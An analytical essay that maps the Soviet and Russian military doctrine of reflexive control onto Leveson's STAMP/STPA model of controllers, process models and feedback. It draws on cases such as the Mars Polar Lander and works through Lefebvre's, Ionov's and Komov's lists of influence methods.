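# Reflexive control as corruption of the controller's process model in STAMP

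## How STAMP explains accidents, and what reflexive control is

STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) is a model of how accidents happen in systems that mix machines, software and people. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) gives the standard account. Older methods look for the part that broke, but Leveson looks for control that failed to keep the system within safe limits, and very often finds that the person or program in charge had a false picture of the system. Reflexive control is a Soviet, later Russian, military doctrine for leading an opponent to a decision that suits you by supplying the grounds for it. The false picture connects the two, so the first thing to understand is how such a picture forms and how it goes wrong without an opponent.

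### Safety as a control problem

Before STAMP, most accident analysis treated accidents as chains of events. Leveson and Thomas (2018) illustrate this with a tank in their handbook for STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis, the hazard analysis method based on STAMP). Moisture gets in, the metal corrodes, the weakened wall gives way at operating pressure, and fragments hit people and equipment. In this model, breaking the chain at any point, for example with a thicker wall or a barrier, prevents injury.

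The chain model has trouble explaining accidents in which no link breaks. The handbook gives an example from the car ferries on the coast of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. The devices worked as their makers intended, but the ferries' motion triggered them because the cars on board had their engines off. On arrival, nobody could drive the rental cars ashore, and the whole ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks came.

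Leveson therefore treats safety as a matter of control. A system has to respect certain constraints, such as aircraft keeping a minimum distance apart or a ferry shutting its car-deck doors before it leaves port, and an accident happens when a constraint is inadequately enforced. Enforcement can be as simple as running the circuit for a high-power outlet through the door that covers it, so that opening the door cuts the power. Leveson calls this a passive control. It works without information, so false information can't defeat it. An active control for the same outlet needs a sensor on the door and a controller that reads the sensor and gives the order to cut the power, and any of these steps can go wrong. Engineers still choose active controls, often with good reason, because they weigh less, work over distances and allow far more flexible designs.

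For active control, Leveson borrows the feedback loop from control engineering. At the top is a controller, which may be a pilot, a program, a manager or a ministry. The controller issues control actions (open the valve, cut the engine, follow this procedure) that run down through actuators to the controlled process. Information about the process runs back up through sensors as feedback. The controller contains a process model, which Leveson and Thomas describe as its internal beliefs about the process and about anything else that bears on the decision. It also contains a control algorithm, the rule that turns those beliefs and the controller's goals into an action. In a person, these are called the mental model and the operating procedure. In a thermostat, a "belief" is just a stored number, and the word doesn't have to mean more than that in STAMP.

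Anything that is to control a process has to meet four conditions, which Leveson lists as follows.

- **Goal.** The controller has something to maintain, such as a set temperature. In STAMP the goal is the safety constraint.
- **Action.** The controller can affect the state of the process.
- **Model.** The controller is, or contains, a model of the process.
- **Observability.** The controller can find out what state the process is in.

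The action condition depends on the downward channel and the observability condition on the upward channel, but the controller has to construct its process model from whatever the upward channel delivers and whatever designers or trainers built in at the start.

Real systems stack these loops. In commercial aviation, air traffic control directs flight crews, crews direct the aircraft's automation, and the automation drives the physical systems. Each controller in the middle is also a controlled process for the level above it. STAMP's control structure diagrams this stack, with control actions on the downward arrows and feedback on the upward ones. Leveson's general version runs from the legislature through regulators and company management to the machinery, with separate hierarchies for developing and operating the system. The controller at each level needs a process model. A refinery manager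 needs a model of how well the safety equipment is working and how well the staff know their drills, while the head of the oil company needs a coarser model that covers every refinery.

Leveson and Thomas warn that the arrows in the diagram stand only for channels. A downward arrow does not mean that anyone obeys, and an upward arrow does not mean that the feedback arrives or is accurate, so the analyst has to ask how each party might actually behave. They also distinguish control from feedback. Control involves purposeful decisions towards a goal, and typically supervision too, whereas a party can give feedback without knowing the higher-level goal. A pilot who declares an emergency can make air traffic control respond at once, but they class the declaration as feedback because pilots have no authority over air traffic control and do not manage the airspace. They admit that beginners struggle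 with the distinction, but say that confusing the two kinds of arrow usually does little damage, because a later step of the analysis will find the same problem from the other direction.

### What a process model holds, and how it goes wrong

In Leveson's account, a process model contains the current state of the process, the relationships that should hold among its variables, and the ways its state can change. A thermostat's model is about the smallest possible, with the current temperature, the setpoint, and perhaps a rule or two about how the temperature changes. Air traffic control needs a model with many variables and transitions. Leveson and Thomas would have an analyst also ask what the controller believes about earlier states, its own past actions and whether they worked, what the equipment can do, what will happen next, and what other controllers are doing.

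Feedback keeps the model current. Suppose the temperature in the thermostat's model is below the setpoint. The thermostat switches the heater on, and the sensor's reports of rising temperature update the model until it reaches the setpoint and the heater goes off. Because the thermostat acts on its model rather than the room's actual temperature, a hot lamp next to the sensor could also turn the heater off while the room is still cold.

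The same is true of more complex controllers. TCAS, the collision avoidance system that airliners carry, does not measure the distance to another aircraft directly. It calculates the distance from a message's round-trip time. Controllers have only measured values, which may be old or inexact, and must infer the true state from them. Leveson cites a basic principle of systems theory that no control system performs better than its measuring channel.

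So a process model can fail to match the process even when everyone involved is honest and reasonably competent. Leveson's book describes many such cases, including some in which the model was wrong from the start. In one, a typing error on the tape that the flight computer used to work out its steering instructions caused the total loss of a Titan/Centaur rocket and the Milstar satellite it was carrying. The tape was in effect part of the process model, so the error made the model wrong. Nobody caught the mistake because each group of testers assumed another group was testing with the real tape, so their model of the testing process was wrong too.

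More often the problem is feedback that is missing, false or late. The crew of the Boeing 757 that crashed near Cali, Colombia, were looking for a waypoint they had already passed, and the cockpit displays left out passed waypoints. In several major accidents, including Three Mile Island, operators commanded a valve to move and an indicator showed that it had, but the designers had wired the indicator to the electrical supply and not to the valve itself. A water utility can measure leftover chlorine quickly to get a rough idea of whether bacteria have got in, or it can analyse samples, which is more accurate but slower. While it waits for the sample results, its information about the water is out of date.

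A controller can also misread correct feedback. The STPA handbook gives the example of an automatic brake controller that slows an aircraft after landing. While the anti-skid function is operating, the wheel-speed signal can briefly drop to zero. This reading is correct, but if the software treats zero wheel speed as meaning that the aircraft has stopped, it will leave the brakes off while the aircraft is still rolling down the runway.

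Finally, the process can change so that a once-accurate model no longer matches it. Engineers analysed the hazards of implanted pacemakers on the assumption that the patient would be an adult lying quietly in the doctor's office while the doctor programmed the device, but doctors later began implanting them in children. Leveson classes such cases under the control algorithm because the procedure no longer fits, though the outdated assumption seems to belong to the model at least as much. In a famous case, the Ariane 5 rocket reused Ariane 4's inertial reference software but flew a different trajectory, which violated one of the software's assumptions. A misreading followed. The inertial unit sent an error message, the attitude control software processed it as data about the rocket's attitude, and the onboard computer sent the engine nozzles a wrong and unsafe command, so the rocket was lost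 shortly after launch.

### The Mars Polar Lander

NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in December 1999 as it descended to the surface. The loss is a very clear example of a wrong process model.

The lander relied on the Martian atmosphere, then a parachute, then software-controlled engines to slow its descent. The software had to shut the engines down the moment the spacecraft landed, to avoid damaging it, and used very sensitive sensors on the landing legs to detect the landing. The sensors also gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, well before landing. Engineers knew about these signals, according to NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001), an entry in the agency's collection of lessons learned, but neither the software requirements nor the test plans called for anyone to verify that the system was immune to them. After engineers corrected some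 wiring, they did not repeat the full leg deployment test. The programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's gives a slightly different account of the requirements: the software did have to ignore such events, but the requirement never specifically described them, so the designers did not account for them properly.

According to Leveson and Thomas, the software was not supposed to be running when the legs unfolded, but the software engineers had started it early to even out the load on the processor. It therefore picked up the false signal and, according to the *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, accepted it once the signal had lasted through two consecutive readings. Nothing cleared the record afterwards. The Mars Program Independent Assessment Team (2000), the outside panel that reviewed NASA's Mars missions, found no requirement to clear spurious signals before the software used the data.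 The false touchdown had no effect at first because the software did not use the leg sensor data for engine shutdown until the lander was 40 metres up. At that height, with a touchdown already on record, the software shut down the engines. On the Dr. Dobb's figures, the lander fell the rest of the way and hit the ground at 22 metres per second, or about 50 miles an hour.

This account is a reconstruction, because the lander sent back no telemetry during its descent that could confirm it. The JPL Special Review Board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), written by a panel at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, lists other plausible failure modes, including loss of control and ground too rough for the design. But the board found the evidence for premature shutdown compelling, and the outside panel called it the most probable cause. Leveson leaves out these qualifications, which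 matters little for her purposes, since the defect was real whether or not it destroyed the lander. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions* reports that engineers were already correcting it on the next lander in March 2000.

In the reconstruction, the only fault in the control loop was a false entry in the process model, "on the surface". The controller was the descent software and the process was the lander. The rule to cut the engines on touchdown was a good one, because leaving them on would have been dangerous. The actuators carried out their commands correctly.

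It is harder to say which of the ordinary flaws this was. Leveson and Thomas describe false sensor signals, which would make it bad feedback. In her earlier book, Leveson says the software misinterpreted noise, which would make it a misreading. The people who wrote the requirements without the transient also had a wrong model of the legs from the start. All three descriptions are fair. The flaws overlap, and an analyst who insists on choosing one will probably miss a place where somebody could have stopped the accident.

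### Unsafe control actions and causal scenarios

STPA turns this way of explaining accidents into a four-step procedure for finding possible accidents before they happen. The analyst first states the losses that matter, the hazards (system states that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment) and the constraints that would prevent those hazards. For the lander, the loss is the loss of the mission, the hazard is hitting the ground too hard, and the constraint is that the lander must not hit the ground too hard. The second step is to draw the control structure.

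In the third step the analyst goes through the control actions and asks how each could be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas recognise four types of unsafe control action, and they maintain that the list is provably complete. Their own examples come from the automatic brakes:

- The controller does not give the action, and a hazard follows. The brakes stay off during the landing roll.
- The controller gives the action, and a hazard follows. The brakes come on during a normal takeoff. Too much braking, too little, or braking on one side only also belong here.
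- The controller gives an action that could have been safe, but too early, too late or out of order. The brakes come on too long after touchdown.
- The action stops too soon or lasts too long, which applies only to actions with a duration. The brakes release before the aircraft is down to taxiing speed.

The lander's shutdown command fits the second type, and arguably the third. An analyst describing an unsafe control action must name the context that makes it unsafe, and that context must be the true state of the world. "The software commands engine shutdown while the lander is 40 metres above the surface" is correct. "The software commands engine shutdown when it wrongly believes it has landed" is a mistake the handbook warns against, because a false belief is a cause of the action, and the analyst identifies causes in the next step.

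In the fourth step, the analyst identifies causal scenarios (the handbook prefers "loss scenarios") by working backwards from an unsafe control action to its possible causes. The controller might physically fail, its control algorithm might be flawed, another controller might give it an unsafe instruction, or its process model might be wrong. The process model may be wrong because feedback was incorrect, was correct but misread or ignored, did not arrive when the controller needed it, or was never provided for. The security extension, STPA-Sec, also considers intentional causes at this step. A second family of scenarios covers safe control actions that never take effect, for example because an actuator jams or a wire comes loose.

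Leveson and Thomas expect the analyst to explain why a controller had a false belief. In one of their worked scenarios, the brake controller does not apply the brakes because its process model wrongly shows the aircraft as still in the air. They mark this scenario as incomplete, then complete it by asking why no touchdown signal arrived after the aircraft had landed. The wheels may have been hydroplaning on a wet runway and not turning fast enough, a filter may have delayed the signal, or a crosswind landing may have put weight on one side only and given conflicting indications.

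A very similar accident happened in Moscow in 2012. A Tupolev landed softly in a crosswind, and its weight-on-wheels switches did not activate, so the software kept the thrust reversers locked, as it is meant to do in flight. The pilots believed the reversers would deploy as usual, and with little runway left they commanded high engine power to stop faster. Without the reversers, the power drove the aircraft forward, and it ended up against a highway embankment. The software and the pilots above it in the control hierarchy were both controllers, and each took an action that would have been right if its process model had been accurate.

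### Reflexive control

Soviet military theorists, by contrast, were interested in false beliefs because they wanted to cause them. The main source in English is *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory and the Military* (2004), by the American analyst Timothy Thomas (not the John Thomas who wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson). He traces the research to the early 1960s and credits the definition of reflexive control to Vladimir Lefebvre, a Soviet theorist who later moved to the West. Lefebvre was working on reflexive games, in which each player reasons about the other's reasoning. Thomas quotes a definition of reflexive control as a process by which "one enemy transmits the reasons or bases for ..."

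Timothy Thomas defines reflexive control more fully as conveying specially prepared information to a partner or an opponent to incline him to voluntarily make a decision that the initiator has chosen in advance. He adds that the target must reach the decision independently, and that the initiator keeps the chosen decision strictly secret. "Reflex" here means imitating the other side's reasoning, not an automatic response. The initiator works out what the target would conclude from what he sees, then arranges what he sees.

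Neither definition requires the information to be false. Lefebvre mentions only reasons and bases, and "specially prepared" information can be a careful selection of truths. Both definitions also leave the choice with the target, which separates reflexive control from plain coercion, although some of the methods Russian officers later listed under the term, such as ultimatums and limited strikes, fit poorly with "voluntarily". The definitions disagree about who the target is. One passage refers to a partner, but elsewhere in the same article the aim is to get an enemy to decide to his own disadvantage.

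The theory was slow to take hold in the armed forces. Major General M. D. Ionov, one of the first officers to see a use for it, began writing in the 1970s. No Soviet military encyclopedia listed the term then, so in many of his early articles he wrote about "control of the enemy" instead. Thomas describes a research phase that lasted until the late 1970s, a practical phase that lasted until the early 1990s, and then two more phases with a psychological emphasis. By February 2001 there was a Russian journal, *Reflexive Processes and Control*, whose editorial council included people from the security services and a few foreigners. The practice is much older than the name. The Russian army had a school of *maskirovka*, or military deception, as early as 1904, and Thomas grants that opposing sides had always used reflexive control intuitively.

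His examples of the doctrine in use are less well supported than his history of it. He reports that some Russians regard the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s, as a classic case, in which Washington got the Soviet Union to exhaust itself trying to match achievements that may have been exaggerated. But this is the losing side's interpretation after the event, and a ruinous decision is weak evidence that someone else planned it.

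A card game shows the idea more clearly because the intention is not in doubt. A player who means to win a lot of money may begin by deliberately losing a little in the first few hands. His opponent decides that the player is weak and raises the stakes. Nobody has forced the opponent to do this or told him anything untrue. The losses were real, and raising the stakes against a weak player is a sensible rule.

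In STAMP's terms, the man opposite is a controller. His bets are control actions, the hands he watches are feedback, and his belief that he faces a weak player is part of his process model. Like the lander's software at 40 metres, he applies a sound rule to that model, and his actions are carried out as intended. The Russian theorists describe a commander in a similar way. In a passage that Thomas quotes, the enemy reaches his decision "based on the idea of the situation which he has formed", and he forms that idea from intelligence, which he interprets through his concepts and experience. In STAMP, the idea would be his process model and the intelligence his feedback. Both accounts explain the bad decision by what the decider believes, without assuming that he is a fool or that his way of deciding is at fault. The lander's process model was wrong because of a jolt in a landing leg, while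 the card player's was wrong because another player had chosen the belief beforehand and worked out which hands to lose to create it.

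## Which parts of a controller reflexive control acts on

In the card game, reflexive control corrupts a controller's process model, but many of the methods listed by Soviet and Russian theorists leave the opponent's perception alone. Some definitions nevertheless come close to treating all reflexive control as deliberate corruption of the process model. *Russian Information Warfare* (2018), an article in the American journal Strategic Studies Quarterly, describes it as settling an adversary's response in advance by altering key factors in how he perceives the world.

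### Lefebvre's list

Chotikul's preliminary study *The Soviet Theory of Reflexive Control in Historical and Psychocultural Perspective* (1986) outlines ten ways of conducting reflexive control, taken from Lefebvre. In four of them, the initiator directly passes the opponent a goal, a doctrine, a decision, or false information about the situation. Most of the others concern nested models, such as what the opponent thinks the initiator believes. The tenth is neutralising the opponent's deductions.

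An invented example shows how the four differ. A commander guards a river with two bridges and keeps his reserve at the southern one. His enemy plans to cross in the south and wants the reserve moved north. Dummy tanks opposite the northern bridge would give the commander a false picture of the situation. A threat to a town near that bridge might give him a new goal, saving the town. Over a longer period, the enemy might lead the commander's staff to adopt a doctrine, such as always sending the reserve to whichever bridge is shelled. A forged order would give him the decision itself.

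Lefebvre's four items correspond almost one for one to the process model, goal, control algorithm and control action in STAMP's account of a controller. This is probably not a coincidence, since Chotikul traces the control half of reflexive control theory to cybernetics, and Leveson took her feedback loop from control engineering. But only the dummy tanks corrupt the commander's beliefs about the river. The forged order requires a false belief about who sent it, while the threat to the town doesn't require any false belief, because the enemy may really intend to shell it.

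Chotikul judges that an opponent's goals and his picture of the situation are easier to influence than the rest of his decision procedure. An account of reflexive control that concentrates on the process model therefore deals with one of the two parts that are easiest to influence.

A second version of the list fits that reading better. Thomas reports ten categories that the American analyst Clifford Reid drew from Soviet sources in the 1980s. Reid's list includes the false picture and the created goal, but omits the doctrine created for the opponent and the transferred decision. Instead, it includes the initiator giving a false view of his *own* doctrine, which would end up in the target's process model. Thomas notes that Reid's first seven categories are essentially deception.

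### The methods of Ionov and Komov

Ionov, the general who began writing on the subject in the 1970s, sorted the methods of reflexive control into four groups in 1995. The first is power pressure, which covers force demonstrations, ultimatums, weapons tests, raised alert levels and limited strikes. The second is presenting false information, through measures such as mock installations, a show of weakness in a strong place, and the deliberate loss of documents. The third is influencing the enemy's decision-making algorithm. The fourth is altering the time the enemy has to decide, through a surprise attack or by giving him an analogy with an earlier conflict, so that he decides in haste.

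Ionov's headings are a poor guide to what the methods do. The false information heading includes leaving an encircled enemy a route to withdraw, but that route exists and the enemy sees it correctly. The decision algorithm heading includes publishing a distorted doctrine and transmitting false background data, which change what the enemy believes but not how he decides. It also includes strikes on key figures and on parts of the control system. In STAMP, such strikes cause physical failure of the controller. Killing a commander doesn't seem to fit reflexive control, since he can no longer make a voluntary decision.

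Colonel S. A. Komov, a prolific Russian writer on information warfare in the 1990s, published a list of twelve entries, two of them named overload. One refers to large amounts of conflicting information, and the other to an excessive number of messages while the enemy is preparing. Another entry, pacification, means persuading the enemy that the attack preparations he is watching are planned training. In the article *Reflexive Control in the Russo-Ukraine War*, the Dutch marine officer De Kievit (2023) calls pacification a classic technique and illustrates it with the Russian exercise Zapad-2021.

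Russian officers disagreed about how much of this belonged under one name. Yüksel (2023), in *The continuity and discontinuity of fundamental military concepts in Russian military thought*, classes reflexive control as an essentially contested concept and describes one camp that treated it as part of information warfare. V. I. Orlyansky objected in 2007 that it also used influence other than information, and that deception might have only limited use in it. A year later he doubted that such methods were yet at all reliable. The lists are therefore best read as descriptions of what officers hoped to do.

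### Leonenko's filter

Between what a commander sees and what he believes there is a step that Lefebvre's four items pass over. Colonel S. Leonenko, writing in 1995, called it the filter. It is a stable set of concepts, knowledge, ideas and experience that helps a commander separate useful information from useless and true from false. The chief task of reflexive control, on his account, is to find the filter's weak link and exploit it. (Thomas also describes the filter as a collective image of the enemy's favourite combat techniques plus a psychological portrait of him. That sounds more like the initiator's notes on the target than like anything in the target's head, and the two descriptions don't quite fit together.)

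STAMP has no box called "filter", but Leveson and Thomas address the same issue when they ask whether a controller misread or ignored correct feedback. The brake software in their example had a filter in Leonenko's sense, the rule that zero wheel speed means the aircraft is stationary. Someone who knew this rule could get the brakes released by stopping the wheels for a moment.

The filter is easy to confuse with the control algorithm because both are standing rules, but the filter turns feedback into beliefs, while the control algorithm turns beliefs into actions. An initiator usually doesn't need to change either. He needs to know them so that he can work out which input will produce the output he wants. A theorist who writes of "acting on" the enemy's doctrine may mean rewriting it or only relying on it.

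Machines have filters too. Leonenko thought computers made reflexive control harder because they process data quickly enough to expose a trick, but in some cases made it easier because they lack human intuition. Thomas gives the example of Kosovo, where Yugoslav forces fooled NATO's sensors and NATO fired on fake targets.

### Placing the methods on the control loop

The table assigns each method to the part of the loop that the initiator changes or, for provocation, relies on. Channel capacity is how much information a channel, or the people reading it, can handle in a given time.

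| Method | Listed by | Part of the loop | Does it need a false belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of the situation | Lefebvre | Feedback, then process model | Yes |
| Goal | Lefebvre | Goals and constraints | No |
| Doctrine | Lefebvre | Control algorithm | No |
| Decision | Lefebvre | Control action, as an instruction from outside | Only about its source |
| Power pressure | Ionov | State of the process, then goals and constraints | No |
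| False information | Ionov | Feedback, then process model | For most entries |
| Influence on the algorithm | Ionov | Process model, control algorithm, or the controller itself | For some entries |
| Decision time | Ionov | Timing | No |
| Distraction: a threat to flank or rear | Komov | Feedback, then process model | Only if the threat is imaginary |
| Paralysis: a threat to a vital interest | Komov | Feedback, then process model | Only if the threat is imaginary |
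| Exhaustion: useless operations | Komov | Means of carrying out actions | Not always |
| Deception: drawing forces to a threatened region | Komov | Feedback, then process model | Usually |
| Division: setting the enemy against his coalition | Komov | Goals and constraints | Not always |
| Pacification: attack disguised as training | Komov | Filter, then process model | Yes |
| Deterrence: a perception of superiority | Komov | Feedback, then process model | Only if it is a bluff |
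| Provocation: drawing the enemy into a useful action | Komov | Control algorithm | No |
| Overload, both entries | Komov | Channel capacity | No |
| Suggestion: legal, moral or ideological influence | Komov | Goals and constraints | No |
| Pressure: discrediting a government to its people | Komov | Goals and constraints, through the population | No |

Some placements are arguable. Exhaustion doesn't fit any part well, because it damages the forces the enemy would use later, and a false belief is only one way to make him waste them. Placing pressure requires STAMP's full hierarchy, because a population that turns against its government changes what the government can risk doing. Even so, most of the entries that need a false belief have descriptions that already contain "false" or a similar word.

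### Deterrence without a bluff

*Russia's Reflexive Control Theory* (Thomas, 2019), a survey for the American research organisation MITRE, quotes several Russian authors who treat deterrence as reflexive control. Malkov, Kovalev and Konyakhin wrote in 2003 that the intended victim of an attack tries to make the aggressor understand that he too would suffer its consequences. If this is true, an aggressor who had underestimated the retaliation now estimates it correctly and does not attack. The initiator has then obtained the decision he wanted by making the controller's process model more accurate.

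Honest deterrence is still a problem for the corruption claim, even though a defender can fairly answer that much deterrence is bluff. Komov mentions only a perception of superiority, and Orlyansky wrote of exaggerating the danger. The 2019 survey also suggests that Russia's inspection satellites could deter by implying that Russia has discovered and neutralised another country's satellites when it may not have.

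The definition offers a better answer. Reflexive control is supposed to hide from the target the decision it is meant to produce, whereas an honest deterrent works by announcing that decision, which is not to attack. On a strict reading, honest deterrence isn't reflexive control, even though the Russian authors call it that. This saves the claim but excludes an application they considered important.

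An initiator can hide his purpose while showing the target only true information, so secrecy does not remove every difficulty. OTH Journal (2017), an online military publication, gives the example of the American general Nathanael Greene, who split his army in the Revolutionary War to force the British general Cornwallis into a decision that suited Greene. The split was real, so if Cornwallis had any false belief, it was about Greene's reasons.

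It helps to ask what the target would do if he knew everything. The card player's opponent would stop raising the stakes if he learned that the early losses were deliberate, so he was raising them because he didn't know. The deterred aggressor already knows everything and still doesn't attack. With Greene, the answer depends on whether Cornwallis had a better reply. If every reply was bad, knowing the plan would not have helped Cornwallis, and his position caused his decision.

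### Provocation

Reid's second category includes provoking an enemy with a threat to which he must rationally respond. In the two-bridge example, the commander's army might already have a rule that sends the reserve to whichever bridge comes under shellfire. The enemy learns of the rule and shells the northern bridge. The commander correctly believes that shells are falling in the north, and he may even suspect a feint, but the rule still sends the reserve north and the enemy crosses in the south.

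An STPA analyst would put the flaw in the control algorithm. However, the rule assumes that shelling means a crossing will follow, which is a belief about the process. The same difficulty arose with Leveson's pacemakers. If the commander has discretion, the flaw does seem to belong in the process model, because he could have asked what the shelling was for. But a subordinate under strict orders, or a program, goes from signal to action without using that belief, so in those cases the flaw is in the control algorithm.

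In that case, whoever wrote the rule made the assumption. STAMP can represent this, since the staff who write procedures are controllers one level up, with process models of their own. Their process model was faulty because it did not include the possibility that an enemy would learn the rule and use it. But the enemy did not corrupt that model, since he told the staff nothing and only exploited what they had failed to foresee. Captain F. Chausov's 1999 definition allows for this, as it requires only information that leads the other side to a decision "appropriate to that information."

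Creating a doctrine, as Lefebvre proposed, is more ambitious because the initiator has to influence the people who write the rules. One of Ionov's methods suggests a way to do this. Repeatedly holding exercises that seem to follow a routine plan could teach the other side's staff that troop movements in that season mean nothing. Once the staff have written this into their procedures, a sentry or warning system can report the next movement accurately without triggering an alarm.

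### Overload

Komov's overload doesn't require the target to believe anything in particular. Say that a headquarters staff can check twenty of the two hundred reports that arrive each hour, and only five of the two hundred matter. If the staff pick at random, they will find a relevant report about once every two hours, even if none of the reports are forged. Chotikul describes a related method that doesn't depend on volume. Soviet research on attention convinced theorists that an adversary who can't find a pattern in what he observes suffers psychological strain and loses the ability to cope, so they advised against repeating a technique.

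The effect on the process model varies. The commander may keep acting on yesterday's picture of the situation, which is now false, or he may rely on the wrong report. He may also know that he doesn't know where the enemy is. In that case his process model contains nothing false, but he acts late or not at all, both of which Leveson and Thomas count as types of unsafe control action. Ionov's timing methods have the same effect by reducing the time available without changing the number of reports.

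Whether overload is still reflexive control depends on what the initiator knows. Chotikul distinguishes a constructive kind, which leads the enemy to make a favourable decision voluntarily, from a destructive kind, which paralyses or destroys the enemy's decision-making procedures. Overload for its own sake is destructive and conveys no grounds for any decision. But many controllers have a default action when in doubt, such as staying put. An initiator who knows the default and wants the controller to follow it can use overload to maintain the doubt. The overload then selects a decision through the control algorithm.

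### The threshold for action

In each of the hard cases, the initiator cares about the controller's beliefs only as a means of influencing what the controller does. An article published by KVBK, a Dutch association for military studies, explicitly describes the goal as control of the receiver's decisions. A controller's belief can change a great deal without changing the controller's decision.

A controller's process model can be wrong without changing what the controller does. Suppose a thermostat is set to 20 degrees, the room is at 15, and a hot lamp beside the sensor warms it to 19. The process model is badly wrong, but the heater stays on as it should. Similarly, the Mars Polar Lander's false record of touchdown was harmless until its control rule began to use that record at 40 metres.

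For a controller that weighs risks, one can write the threshold down. Let *p* be the commander's probability that the attack will come in the north. Moving the reserve costs him *C* whatever happens, because it weakens the south, and losing an undefended northern bridge would cost him *L*. If he stays, he expects to lose *pL*. He therefore moves the reserve when

*pL* > *C*, that is, when *p* > *C*/*L*.

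With *C* = 4 and *L* = 10, the threshold is 0.4. Dummy tanks that raise his estimate from 0.05 to 0.35 severely corrupt his process model but don't change his decision. If his estimate is already 0.38, a single intercepted message that raises it to 0.42 is enough to change his decision.

The initiator can also change the threshold without changing *p*. If the commander's government decides, after a press campaign, that the northern town must not fall on any account, *L* might rise to 20, which would lower the threshold to 0.2. A commander who still puts the chance of a northern attack at 0.3 would then move the reserve. Komov's suggestion and pressure could work this way, and so could honest deterrence, which makes attacking more harmful to the attacker. Real troop movements can change *C*.

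The argument holds even if commanders don't do this arithmetic, as long as they choose between a few distinct actions. If the action varies continuously, as when a controller adjusts brake pressure, every error in the process model has some effect, and there is no single threshold to cross.

Thomas's account of Moscow in October 1993 looks like a threshold case. Members of parliament had occupied the Russian White House, the parliament building, and for days President Yeltsin could not get them out. During a large demonstration, the police let protesters overrun one of their communications posts while the authorities broadcast a staged conversation in which two senior officers discussed storming the building and killing the speaker, Ruslan Khasbulatov. Within minutes, Khasbulatov and his ally Alexander Rutskoi came out and urged the crowd to capture the television station, which gave Yeltsin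 a reason to act against them. The two men almost certainly already thought an assault possible, but the broadcast seems to have convinced them that one was imminent enough to act on. They presumably heard it through the captured post. The story needs some caution because Thomas got it from a lieutenant in the interior ministry and writes that the military "reputedly" did this.

An initiator who wants to cross a threshold has to know roughly where it is. This is hard to reconcile with a claim Chotikul reports from Soviet experiments, that reflexive control can work without feedback from the target and that the initiator can omit it where it is costly. She gives no details of the experiments. Without feedback, the initiator can't tell 0.05 from 0.38, so he would have to know the target extremely well or push much harder than necessary, which makes discovery more likely.

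For a safety analyst, a process model's distance from a threshold is worth checking as well as its accuracy. An accurate model may be so close to a threshold that one false report would push it across, while a rather inaccurate one may be far from any threshold. STPA suits this problem because it searches backward from an unsafe control action to its causes, and the initiator also plans backward, from the decision he wants to the grounds for it.

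### A wider formulation

Corruption of the process model explains the false picture of the situation, most of Ionov's false information, pacification, and the versions of distraction, paralysis and deterrence that rest on an imaginary threat. It can be stretched to cover cases like Greene's, where only the purpose is hidden. Provocation has to be explained by the control algorithm, overload by channel capacity, and haste by timing. Created goals, deterrence that rests on a real threat, and Komov's suggestion have to be explained by goals and constraints.

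To cover all these cases, reflexive control might be defined as choosing the conditions under which a controller decides so that the controller's own way of deciding leads to the action the initiator wants. These conditions include what feedback the controller gets, how much of it and when, the real state of the process, and what the controller would lose by taking each option. A false process model is then one result, probably the most common. This definition excludes strikes on the control system because they stop the controller from deciding.

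The wider definition also covers a shopkeeper who cuts his prices, since he chooses conditions so that customers will decide as he likes. Ionov noticed this link with advertising, where "temptation by benefit" was one of the techniques he recognised. Requiring the initiator to hide the decision he is aiming at, as the older definition does, would exclude shopkeepers, but it would also exclude honest deterrence. The wider definition is better for finding hazards, because a controller that acts unsafely under honest pressure still causes the loss.

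The formulation also assumes that the controller's way of deciding is fixed, but it can change over months or years. Chausov wrote in 2017 that reflexive control can change the enemy's goals as well as his methods. The threat to the town only exploits what the commander already valued, whereas a long campaign of moral or ideological suggestion may change what he values. STAMP can place such a change in the levels above him, where governments and staffs set the goals and write the procedures. An analyst who draws only the commander's control loop will find that his beliefs were accurate and that he applied his rule correctly, but will not see where the decision came from.

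## STAMP's argument that intent does not matter

Leveson's treatment of deceived controllers is simpler than the wider formulation of reflexive control. She holds that analysts can treat a belief planted by an enemy as one more way for a process model to go wrong. Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, presented STPA-Sec, which rests on this idea. They wanted security analysts to focus less on threats, as the immediate causes of losses, and more on the system structure that lets threats do damage. Leveson developed the reasoning with Young in 2014 and restated it alone in 2020. If she is right, reflexive control adds to the safety analyst's list of causes of flawed process models but does not pose a new kind of problem.

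### The argument

Leveson begins by defining safety as freedom from losses, which may be deaths, wrecked equipment, a failed mission or damage to a firm's reputation. The definition doesn't mention causes, so it covers losses caused by attackers as well as accidental ones. She also treats "vulnerability", the security engineer's word, as basically the same as "hazard". But she grants that definitions are choices and can't be right or wrong, so this part of the argument shows only that safety and security engineers can share an analysis if they want to.

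A controller acts on its process model regardless of how the model's contents got there. Leveson and Young use the example of friendly fire, where a crew shoots at a friendly aircraft that they take for an enemy. The crew shoots whether they lost a feedback link or someone deliberately fed them false feedback. That seems right, since a thermostat next to a hot lamp leaves the heater off whether somebody forgot the lamp there or put it there deliberately.

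Leveson then turns to remedies. An operator who believes that a valve is already closed won't close it, whether a broken sensor or a hostile actor gave him that belief. The hostile actor adds paths to the dangerous state, she says, but does not necessarily change how a designer prevents the operator's mistake. The word "necessarily" leaves room for cases in which the designer does need something different.

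Leveson and Young also argue on practical grounds that defenders can change their own system but know little about their attackers and have even less control over them. It may never be possible to find out whether somebody intended a loss. A system probably has far fewer vulnerabilities than threats, so closing one vulnerability stops many attacks, including attacks by insiders and attacks nobody has thought of. A team that prepares for the most sophisticated attacker may lose to an unsophisticated one who exploits a mistake in the requirements.

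Leveson concludes that intentionality "simply adds some additional causal scenarios to the hazard analysis." She and Young still call adversary action a critical consideration, but they object to starting the analysis with it. They would have analysts first identify which system states to prevent, and then consider threats. Saying that intent does not matter therefore slightly overstates their claim.

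### What STPA-Sec adds to STPA

STPA-Sec has the same steps as STPA, with some changes of vocabulary. The only addition comes at the last step, when analysts looking for causal scenarios also ask how an adversary could inject, spoof, tamper with, intercept or learn the feedback and other information on which the control loop depends.

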